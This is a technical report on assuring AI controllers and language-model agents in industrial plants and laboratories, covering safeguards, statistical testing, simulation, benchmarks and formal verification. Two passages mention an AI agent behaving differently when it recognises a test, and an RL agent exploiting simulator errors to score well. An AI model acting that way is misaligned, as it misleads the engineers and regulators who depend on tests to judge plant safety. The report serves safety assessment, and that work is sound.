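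In April 2022, JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business, including the plant, to the ENEOS group, which formed ENEOS Materials to run it. The new owner adopted the agent permanently after running it for about another year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the agent had kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. By 2026, Sakura was reporting more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the model.

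Those four years cover more than one version of the model. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. In its later account, the company says that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements can be true if the engineers chose to improve a model that would still have worked. In that case, the 35-day trial tested one version and most of the following year's operation tested another. Anyone citing this record in a safety case has to specify which version ran for how long.

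The companies have published figures for steam, hours of operation and the liquid level, which the agent keeps within 5 per cent of its target. Their accounts omit the figures a safety engineer would need most: how often the agent reached its limits, how often operators switched it off, and how the number of alarms and trips compared with that under manual control. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate how many demands the agent places on the plant's safeguards.

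### From one column to a gas plant

The learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant use the same algorithm on a more hazardous process, acid gas removal. An amine solution strips carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled its core process. Early results were a 10 to 15 per cent cut in amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity and much less manual intervention.

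When Yokogawa announced these results in October 2025, the detailed evaluation was still under way. The company gave no counts of alarms, trips or overrides. The savings cannot replace those counts, because a process can use less amine and steam by running closer to its limits. An owner would want to see how often the treated gas approached its hydrogen sulphide limit before and after the agents took over.

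AI control has since become a product feature. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced a version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. The Yokkaichi evidence gives a buyer a reason to try the method, but it covers only two valves on one column, so the buyer would still need its own simulator checks and period of human review.

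### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had already dealt with many of the same design problems. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier system that only recommended settings to operators, who found that carrying them out took too much work. In the newer version, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system chose the actions that used the least energy within its safety constraints and sent them to the data centre.

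Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked them against a separate set of limits. Other software monitored the constraints continuously and gradually moved the cooling to a neutral state if the AI violated one. The cloud system and the data centre stayed in constant communication, conventional rules were ready to take over, and operators could override the AI at any time.

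The confidence check depends on the model, whose confidence can be high even when it is wrong, particularly in conditions unlike its training data. The check may therefore fail when it is most needed. The local limits do not have this weakness. DeepMind also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 to around 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute this growth to additional data, and they planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured. Both changes make earlier safety evidence less relevant, because it was gathered with a different model or under different conditions. Gamble and Gao write that the system operated safely, but they do not say how often it violated a constraint, how often the conventional rules took over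 or how many commands the local system rejected.

It is also relatively safe to switch off an agent in a data centre, because the conventional cooling controls can resume, but handing over control of a reactor in the middle of a shutdown sequence could itself be dangerous.

### Agents at X-ray laboratories

Some of the most explicit advice on giving language-model agents access to equipment comes from the Advanced Photon Source, a US government laboratory in Illinois. Its accelerator keeps electrons circulating in a ring, where they emit X-rays for dozens of experimental stations. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) describes agents working both at the stations and on the accelerator.

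At one X-ray microscope, a scientist asked an agent for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated its centre and passed those coordinates to one scanning tool, whose fixed code controlled the instrument. Du and colleagues recommend this arrangement because an agent that chooses among tested procedures has fewer ways to go wrong than one that commands each motor and shutter.

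The accelerator is harder to divide up, since every station depends on it and its control system has a few million channels. Most of the agents' access is therefore read-only. Where they can write, software checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. So far, the laboratory has let agents write only as part of defined procedures, such as a magnet scan that measures the electron beam. The Advanced Light Source in California is stricter. Its assistant needs an operator's approval for every write to the control system, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025).

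Du and colleagues advise operators to treat an agent as fallible and never to rely on its prompt for safety, because the model may misread or misapply an instruction. Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be set in the equipment's firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise in fixed tool code. They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that allows reading but blocks writing, except on the channels a particular task needs. No change to the agent's code can lift that restriction. Consequential or irreversible actions should require human confirmation, and a lock should stop two programs from commanding the same instrument at once.

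One of the laboratory's own tools, BAIT MCP, executes an agent's commands on the instruments immediately. Its developers left human approval to the software that runs the agent, so that each site would have one approval policy in one place. If that software has no approval step, the equipment moves without review. The queue beneath the tool refuses a command while a scan is running, but it cannot detect a person moving the same motor by hand or another program writing to it directly. An industrial plant has the same weakness if operators, an optimiser and an agent can all write to one controller by different routes.

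Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the accelerator platform does not yet have a way to settle conflicts between agents that try to control the same subsystem. They say this has caused no practical difficulty while write access remains so limited. Their paper describes demonstrations and recommended practice but does not report rates of error, refusal or operator override.

### What an uneventful record leaves out

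These cases show that a learned controller can run a difficult process for years, and that language-model agents can complete simple control tasks on real equipment. However, the agents were working inside safeguards. If a filter blocks every bad command, the plant's measurements look the same as if the agent had issued none. Only Joo and Kim published the blocked commands, which were 41 per cent of those their filter received, but their agents had to find the limits by trial and error.

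The owners also chose jobs in which staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation. Staff at Yokkaichi said this was why they had no worries about the trial. Such jobs are a good place to start, but they provide little evidence about processes in which a person has only seconds to intervene or the fallback is itself risky. None of the accounts describes a live agent dealing with a serious upset such as a loss of cooling, making a mistake while a safeguard was already out of service, or being fed false sensor readings by an attacker. Accidents often need a combination of such events, and a few years at a few sites may not include even one.

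When engineers cannot follow an agent's reasoning, it is harder for them to infer from its record how it will handle new disturbances. They can sometimes argue that a conventional controller will cope with a new disturbance because they understand why it coped with the old ones. The Yokkaichi operators could see that the agent's unexpected valve movements worked, but they could not tell from that success alone whether the same policy would work in an upset it had never met.

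Owners could learn much more from the same operating hours if vendors published what happened when agents reached their limits. Before giving weight to a vendor's years without an incident, an owner should ask for the hours run by each version of the model, the commands the safeguards blocked, the times operators took over and the trips that followed the agent's actions.

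## How much confidence can testing give?

A period of trouble-free operation, such as the 35 days at Yokkaichi, is a test that the agent has passed. Engineers can calculate how strong a claim such a test supports, and for rare accidents the claim is usually weak.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*. It gets through *n* independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is no higher than *p*, engineers need a test so long that a system which fails that often would pass it with probability only 1 − *C*:

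(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

In one version of the reactor example, the safety function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would require about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure (ln 0.01 / ln 0.999). A reactor that produces one demand a year would take about 4,600 years to produce that many, so engineers have to create the demands themselves.

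For equipment that runs continuously, the number of hours replaces the number of demands. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a test length of about three divided by the claimed failure rate. A claim of at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the lowest rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary control system, requires a test of 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. The rounded figure in the reactor's safety case, 0.1 a year, requires 30 years. Ten identical reactors running the same agent could complete those 30 years of testing in three years.

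The rule can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a completed trial. Thirty-five days without a failure exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/35 a day, or about 31 failures a year. An agent that caused a dangerous excursion once a fortnight on average would still have an 8 per cent chance of completing the trial without one.

A test of this length is also hard to pass. An agent that causes exactly 0.1 excursions a year has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one. To have a 90 per cent chance, its excursion rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the claimed rate. If one excursion occurs, and the engineers neither change the agent nor abandon the claim, the test has to last 47 years instead of 30.

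### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every demand as an independent trial. When a reactor runs steadily on the same feed for a week, the agent makes nearly the same decision hundreds of times, so the later successes add little evidence to the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in extreme cases, additional clean runs can eventually reduce the confidence of a cautious assessor who has little other evidence. This is because a long clean run could come from a reliable program, or from an unreliable one whose successive outcomes tend to repeat.

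Test conditions must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert its reliability in one environment into a figure for another. If the trials leave out the reactor's start-up, they cannot support a claim that includes it, however long they last. A language model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

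Engineers must also be able to detect the agent's failures during the test. If a relief valve or an alert operator prevents an accident, the agent has still failed, and the engineers must count that failure. They should therefore define a failure before the test begins, for example as any pressure above the alarm limit, and detect it with instruments the agent does not control. If they detect only half the failures, they need 60 years without a detected failure, instead of 30, to support the same claim.

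Finally, the calculation requires the system to stay the same throughout the test, which is difficult to arrange when the supplier regularly updates the software.

### The limits for very reliable systems

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft and similar systems. Their example must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

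Finding and repairing faults does not remove the need for long testing. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a control program's estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as its developers fixed more faults. The total testing needed rose from 22 times the first mean to 70 times the second, because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and testing rarely triggers the ones that remain.

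Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*. The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, the chance of ten more years without a failure is less than 1 per cent after 35 days without one, and 29 per cent after four years.

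These results are most damaging to claims far stronger than the one in the reactor's safety case. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliable" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the agent that runs the reactor needs only 10⁻⁵. One plant cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁵ in a reasonable time, but a large fleet might. An agent that acted continuously as a SIL 4 safety function would need at least 34,000 failure-free years. British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

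### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The 30-year figure leaves out everything the engineers knew about the agent beforehand, which a Bayesian calculation includes. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on other evidence, and then updates these probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01 a year, but not a separate probability for every rate.

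In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method updates every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable answer.

For the reactor, suppose the engineers have confidence θ that the agent causes at most 0.01 dangerous excursions a year, which is ten times better than the claim of 0.1. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.01, the worst rate that this belief allows. It puts the remaining probability just above 0.1, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. After *T* clean years, the confidence in the claim is

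θe^(−0.01*T*) / [θe^(−0.01*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−0.1*T*)].

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01 a year | Clean years needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 94% | 2 |

The method can make a test feasible, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes for self-driving vehicles, but only if the assessor is already fairly confident. With a prior of 90 per cent, one clean year raises confidence in the claim only to 91 per cent. Most of the final confidence comes from the prior, so a regulator should examine the evidence for the prior at least as closely as the operating record.

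*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) lists some possible sources of prior confidence. For conventional software, they include a sound design and a careful development process. For a self-driving vehicle, they include proofs about parts of the learned software's behaviour and about the separate safety subsystems. Engineers can inspect little of an opaque agent's design, so much of the prior confidence has to come from what surrounds the agent. For example, if a hard-wired limit makes most dangerous commands impossible, engineers have a reason to expect few excursions from the agent and limit together.

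A supplier's record is a weaker source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successes out of three give 80 per cent, and the reactor would still need 17 years without an excursion. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. The supplier must also know that the earlier agents met a target of 0.01 excursions a year, which a few years of operation cannot establish.

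Owners can limit the risk while they collect evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which deployment proceeds in stages and each stage without a failure improves the worst-case prediction for the next. A reactor's owner could first allow the agent to change the temperature by one degree, and later by more. As with Google's cooling system, evidence from the narrower range would count only partly towards the claim that larger changes are safe.

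### Simulation, fault injection and shadow operation

Simulation can supply test hours much faster than a plant can. Butler and Finelli found that very slow systems benefit most, because a computer can run through their few decisions quickly. An agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million of them in 300,000 hours. If a simulator and a learned controller together need one second per decision, one computer can finish the test in two weeks. A language-model agent that takes 30 seconds per decision would need more than a year, though engineers could run many copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to compute each decision, and that somebody must determine whether each result is correct.

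In each simulated episode, the agent reads the sensors and sends a command. The simulator calculates how the temperature, pressure and composition respond, and returns new readings. The cycle repeats until the episode ends, and a separate check records whether any variable crossed its limit. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that engineers keep matched to measurements from that plant, so it includes, for instance, the fouling in the plant's heat exchanger.

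Engineers can also simulate events that are too dangerous or rare to wait for. In fault injection, they make a simulated sensor stick, stop a pump or delay the response from one of the agent's tools. In scenario search, software varies the conditions to find the ones that bring the plant closest to a limit. The search might show that the agent can handle cold feed or a failed pump, but not both at once.

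Searched scenarios are deliberately unrepresentative, so engineers cannot use them in the failure-free formula. Engineers have to weight each failure by how often its conditions occur. If cold feed and a failed pump coincide once in 50 years and the agent then fails half the time, this combination adds 0.01 excursions a year, a tenth of the reactor's allowance. A search that finds no failures does not establish a failure rate, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

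Lists of scenarios derived from written rules are also incomplete. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated tests for business agents from structured descriptions of each industry's regulations. These tests covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, which was more than the 33.1 per cent covered by tests built around imagined types of user, but still less than half.

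In shadow operation, the agent receives live readings from the real plant and chooses commands, which software records but does not carry out. This exposes the agent to real noise, weather and equipment faults. Tuan and Sanyal ran a bank's screening agent this way. It handled 27 customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a sanctions list, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Staff could find the right answers by checking the list.

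Such a check is rarely possible in a plant. Suppose a shadow agent issues a command to cool the reactor by two degrees and the operator leaves the temperature alone. Nobody learns what the cooling would have done, and the agent's next decision responds to a state that its command would have changed. Shadow operation can therefore reveal bad individual decisions but not the overshoot or oscillation that a series of them would cause. The advisory period at Yokkaichi did show the effects of the recommendations that operators accepted, but not of those they rejected.

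### How simulator error limits the claim

Every simulator leaves something out, so simulated tests rely on the assumption that the omissions don't matter. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating such assumptions cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever one is false. If the simulator misrepresents the plant on a fraction *q* of real demands, and the agent fails with probability *p* on the rest, its overall failure probability is at most *p* + *q*.

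About 46,000 failure-free simulated demands would support a *p* of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence. But if *q* is 1 in 1,000, the claim about the real plant can be no better than the sum of the two, 1.1 in 1,000. Ten million more simulated demands would reduce *p* almost to zero, but the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. At that point, engineers gain more from improving the simulator or comparing it with the plant.

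That comparison is hardest for a runaway reaction or an emergency shutdown, where the owner most needs the simulator to be right but has few or no measurements. The estimate of *q* may then depend mainly on the judgement of the engineers who built the simulator.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator may learn commands that earn a high score only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulated reactor cools faster than the real one, for example, the agent may learn to run too close to the temperature limit. A test in the same simulator contains the same error, so the agent will pass. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing in a second simulator that another team built from different data, and by comparing the agent's most unusual strategies with measurements from the plant.

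### Judging control code by what the plant does

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested PLC programs written by language models. Each model wrote a program from a description of the task but did not control the equipment itself. The researchers then ran the program in a loop with simulated machinery, whose response determined the next sensor readings.

Such a loop exposes errors that are hard to see in the code. One program closed a gripper, waited for a fixed time and raised a lift. The commands were in the right order, but when the gripper took slightly longer to close, but still within its permitted range, the lift rose without the workpiece.

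The October 2026 benchmark has 100 tasks, half on moving machinery into position and half on handling materials. Kim and colleagues designed them from 2,201 industrial project files and related documents. They created 473 cases by varying the starting state, the equipment's response times and the incoming requests, and they recorded success and safety violations separately. The results for GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model from OpenAI, were as follows.

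| Difficulty | What the program must coordinate | Tasks | Cases that succeeded | Safety violations in motion tasks | Safety violations in handling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Steps within one basic function | 30 | 84.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 40 | 84.1% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Hard | Separate jobs that share equipment or space | 30 | 24.5% | 65.1% | 32.2% |

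Almost all of GPT-5.5's programs passed an initial check of their format and their connections to sensors and actuators, but 37 per cent of those that passed then failed their task, broke a safety constraint or both. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, the success rates of the six models they tested rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. Four workflows in which software checked and revised GPT-5.5's code brought no consistent improvement.

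In one failure, the model made the same mistake in a program and in the properties used to check it. The program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor turned on once the receiver had the piece. The model took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper, and the gripper never opened. The model had also written the properties that the program must satisfy, with the same misreading, and the program passed a formal check against them. That check placed no restrictions on the sensor inputs and included no model of the plant, so it could not show that the signal would never arrive.

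Kim and colleagues tested their evaluator with reference programs, which succeeded in all 473 cases, and with 542 deliberately faulty programs, each of which triggered the rule it was meant to break. But they did not compare the simulated machinery with measurements from physical equipment, and the simulator omits contact forces, so a simulated workpiece cannot slip from a weak grip. A failure in PLCWorld is therefore better evidence than a success. The gripper that waits for an impossible signal would also wait on a real machine, but a program that passes might still drop the workpiece.

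The benchmark also shows how much information is lost when trials are not independent. GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, and each program faced several cases, for a total of 1,419. The model's success rate was 62.7 per cent. Kim and colleagues allowed for the grouping of cases by task and obtained a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55.4 to 69.9 per cent, the same width that about 170 independent cases would have given.

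### What tests of the parts miss

An agent combines a model with a prompt, tools and often a memory or other agents. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system will stay within its limits, because information can be lost or altered whenever one part passes it to another.

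*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) constructs an industrial example in which an agent investigates an electrical fault in a motor drive. The agent's telemetry tool returns correctly formatted settings that date from before a firmware update. The agent uses them to recommend a higher current limit and a restart, which the updated drive cannot safely accept. It does not consult the agent that monitors temperature, and a second restart instruction goes out by another route. Each part could pass its own test, since the tool returns valid data and the recommendation would have suited the old firmware. Only a test of the whole sequence that includes the firmware version would reveal the danger.

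The example shows what to include in a test: old data, tools that respond late or disagree, and two routes to the same equipment. It is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this kind of failure happens. Mirto and colleagues still recommend ordinary tests for the parts that behave predictably, such as software that converts units or checks a setpoint's range.

Language-model agents also need repeated trials of each scenario, because the same plant state can lead to different sequences of actions. If an agent mishandles a particular pump failure 1 time in 20, it will probably pass a single trial. Engineers need 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. A library of 1,000 scenarios would require 59,000 trials, which is practical in a simulator but not on a plant.

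### Why a new version restarts the count

Test hours are evidence about the combination of model, prompt, tools and plant that was tested. A change to any of these can alter the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the repaired program may be. After changing a conventional program, engineers can at least trace which functions the new code affects and concentrate their testing on those, but they cannot do this after retraining a model.

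A new prompt doesn't change the model's values, but it becomes part of the input to every decision. An added sentence that tells the agent to save steam could affect how it responds to falling pressure. A change to a tool can alter the agent's behaviour just as easily, for example if a supplier's update makes the tool return a stored reading when the live one is late. Mirto and colleagues also include memory, because an agent that stores notes on past events can behave differently after a month even if nobody has updated it. Of the 262 papers in their survey, only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence remains valid over time.

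Frequent updates make it almost impossible to support claims that require long operation through operation alone. Suppose ten reactors use the same agent and its supplier updates it every six months. Each version accumulates five reactor-years. If no excursions occur in that time, the owner can rule out only rates above 0.6 excursions per reactor-year at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a claim of no more than 0.1 before the next update would require 60 reactors.

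Discarding all the old evidence after a change may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the common "all-or-nothing" practice of either keeping or discarding all the earlier evidence, and instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from before and after the change. The new test can then be shorter, but the assessor must still give a reason to believe that the change did no harm.

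Suppose the owner is 95 per cent confident, in the Bayesian sense, that the old agent met its target, and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. Without further assumptions, these figures guarantee only 85 per cent confidence that the new version meets the target. After three such updates with no new evidence, the guaranteed confidence falls to 65 per cent.

The owner can rebuild some confidence by running the new version through the old scenarios and comparing its decisions with the previous version's. But if the developers used those scenarios to correct the agent, a clean result shows mainly that they fixed the failures they knew about. The owner also needs to test the new version on scenarios the developers have not seen, and then run it in shadow operation for a period. The plant should keep the old version until the new one has passed both tests, so the contract must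 prevent the supplier from replacing the model, prompt or tools without the owner's consent.

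## What can be formally proved about the agent and its plant?

Formal verification covers every situation in a mathematical model of the system, while testing covers only the situations that engineers try. Engineers can finish the verification before they connect the agent to the plant. The proof applies only to the model, however, so its value depends on what engineers can model and how accurately. They can already prove useful requirements of real PLC programs and small neural networks. A learned controller combined with its plant is much harder to verify, and nobody can yet prove much about a language model's decisions.

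### Logic inside the PLC

PLC programs suit formal verification because they repeat one cycle, called a scan, and mostly handle true-or-false values. A model checker searches all the states a program can reach for one that violates a requirement. At the start of each scan, it lets every input take any value. If it finds a violation, it reports the sequence of inputs that leads there, called a counterexample.

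PLCverif, developed at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the most mature open-source tool for verifying PLC programs. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on the system that keeps people away from the beam of a CERN accelerator. One function, about 700 lines long, decides whether the doors and emergency handles are in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ possible combinations. PLCverif took 41 seconds to prove that the function meets its requirement for all 16 groups of safety equipment.

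A modern model checker turns the program and the negation of the requirement into a logical formula, because there are too many combinations for any computer to try one at a time. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the requirement holds in every case.

In a longer function, PLCverif found a missing variable in a formula in the design document and a bug in the conditions for releasing an access key. The team corrected the program before the system went into use. The method had difficulty with other functions because they had so many possible states. *PLCverif* (2022) describes this "state-space explosion" as one of the main obstacles to wider use.

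*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from verifying single functions to verifying a complete safety-critical project, the personnel access system of the German accelerator laboratory GSI. The program used Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The CERN team wrote its own version of each function from the documentation and simulations, then checked it against the simulated scenarios. Its version of one function, which raises an error if a device's feedback is wrong for too long, took about 100 lines. If a Siemens function behaves differently from the team's version in a case that nobody simulated, the proof does not apply to the real program.

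PLCverif's default method also checks only a chosen number of scans, so it could miss a later violation. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that removes this limit with a method called *k*-induction. The tool shows that no violation occurs in the first *k* scans, and then that any *k* scans without a violation must be followed by another scan without one. Together these results cover an unlimited number of scans. On programs with timers, the tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster than an older method for unlimited proofs. The 18 test programs controlled things such as traffic lights, lifts and tank levels, so the results are weak evidence about a program that runs a whole refinery unit.

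Proofs about a PLC program are useful when an agent writes the setpoints, because the model checker can treat the agent's setpoint as an input that may take any value. If engineers prove that the PLC never passes on a temperature target above 85 °C, the proof holds for any setpoint the agent could write, so they don't need to know how the agent reasons. The proof also remains valid when the supplier replaces the agent, provided the PLC program stays the same.

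### A small neural controller

A trained controller consists of many weighted sums, most of them followed by a simple switch. The most common switch is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*), which returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose *y* is the size of a valve movement and must never exceed 1.5. Even a million tests would leave untested points between them. Bound propagation instead carries whole ranges of values through the network. The differences *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, and their sum, *y*, is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both ReLUs to return 1 at once, although the two differences cannot both be positive.

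Case splitting handles this by considering each sign separately. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second term is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, so the requirement holds.

This network needed only two cases, but each additional ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number. Fifty independent ones would give 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by using better bounds. When *z* is between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

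*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting. This rarely happens with larger networks. For those, the verifier calculates linear bounds, splits only the regions where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these regions at once.

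Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit averaged less than two and a half minutes per problem. The problems varied greatly in size, and those most like control tasks used fairly small networks.

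| What the network does | Adjustable values | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies that simple control systems stay safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Predicts settings for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some problems about the 138-million-value network allow only one pixel to change, whereas a controller's requirement may cover its whole operating range. Some much smaller networks are hard to verify even though their developers trained them to resist small input changes. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14 per cent of 10,000 problems about one of these networks, with a limit of nearly 17 minutes per problem.

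Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. An owner who relies on a verifier's answer should therefore want a second tool to confirm it.

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves, may be small enough for these methods. For a reactor, engineers might prove that the policy opens the cooling valve at least 60 per cent whenever the measured temperature is above 90 °C. The proof would cover every combination of readings in the stated ranges, but it would not explain why the policy does this or show whether 60 per cent is enough to stop the temperature rising.

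### The controller and the plant together

To prove that the temperature stays within its limit, engineers have to include the plant. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe a system in which each state determines the next:

next state = *x* + (*F*(*x*) + *Bu*(*x*) + *ε*)*δ*.

Here *x* is the plant's present state, *F*(*x*) is how the plant would change by itself, and *u*(*x*) is the network's command. The matrix *B* converts the command into its effect on the plant, *ε* is a disturbance and *δ* is the length of a time step. The system meets its safety requirement if no permitted starting state or disturbance leads to an unsafe state.

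One way to check this is to calculate a region containing every state the plant could reach after one step, then use that region to calculate the next. Each region usually includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and the excess builds up. If every step made the region 5 per cent wider than necessary, it would be about 130 times as wide as necessary after 100 steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, says that this accumulation restricts such tools to limited periods. Akinwande and colleagues reduce the excess by tracking how the states at different steps depend on one another. They report a significant improvement over earlier tools but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

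A barrier certificate can provide a proof without a time limit. It is a function *h* of the plant's state that separates the states where the plant starts from the unsafe ones, and that the plant cannot carry across zero. It must meet three conditions:

- *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every state *x* in which the plant may start.
- *h*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state *x*.
- If *h*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *h* is also at most 0 in every state that can follow *x*.

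The plant starts on the safe side of the boundary *h* = 0 and no single step can take it across, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For a plant that changes continuously, the condition on steps is usually replaced by the requirement that *h* be falling wherever it equals 0.

Let *x* be the difference between a reactor's temperature and its target. Suppose the reactor starts within 5 degrees of the target and is unsafe if it is more than 10 degrees away. At each step, the controller halves the difference and a disturbance *d* adds or subtracts up to 3 degrees, so the next difference is 0.5*x* + *d*. Engineers could choose *h*(*x*) = *x*² − 64, which is zero when the temperature is 8 degrees from the target.

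At the start, *h* is at most 25 − 64 = −39. In an unsafe state, it is above 100 − 64 = 36. If the temperature is within 8 degrees of the target, it will be within 0.5 × 8 + 3 = 7 degrees at the next step, so *h* stays below zero. The reactor therefore remains safe however long it runs, as long as each step does halve the difference and disturbances never exceed 3 degrees.

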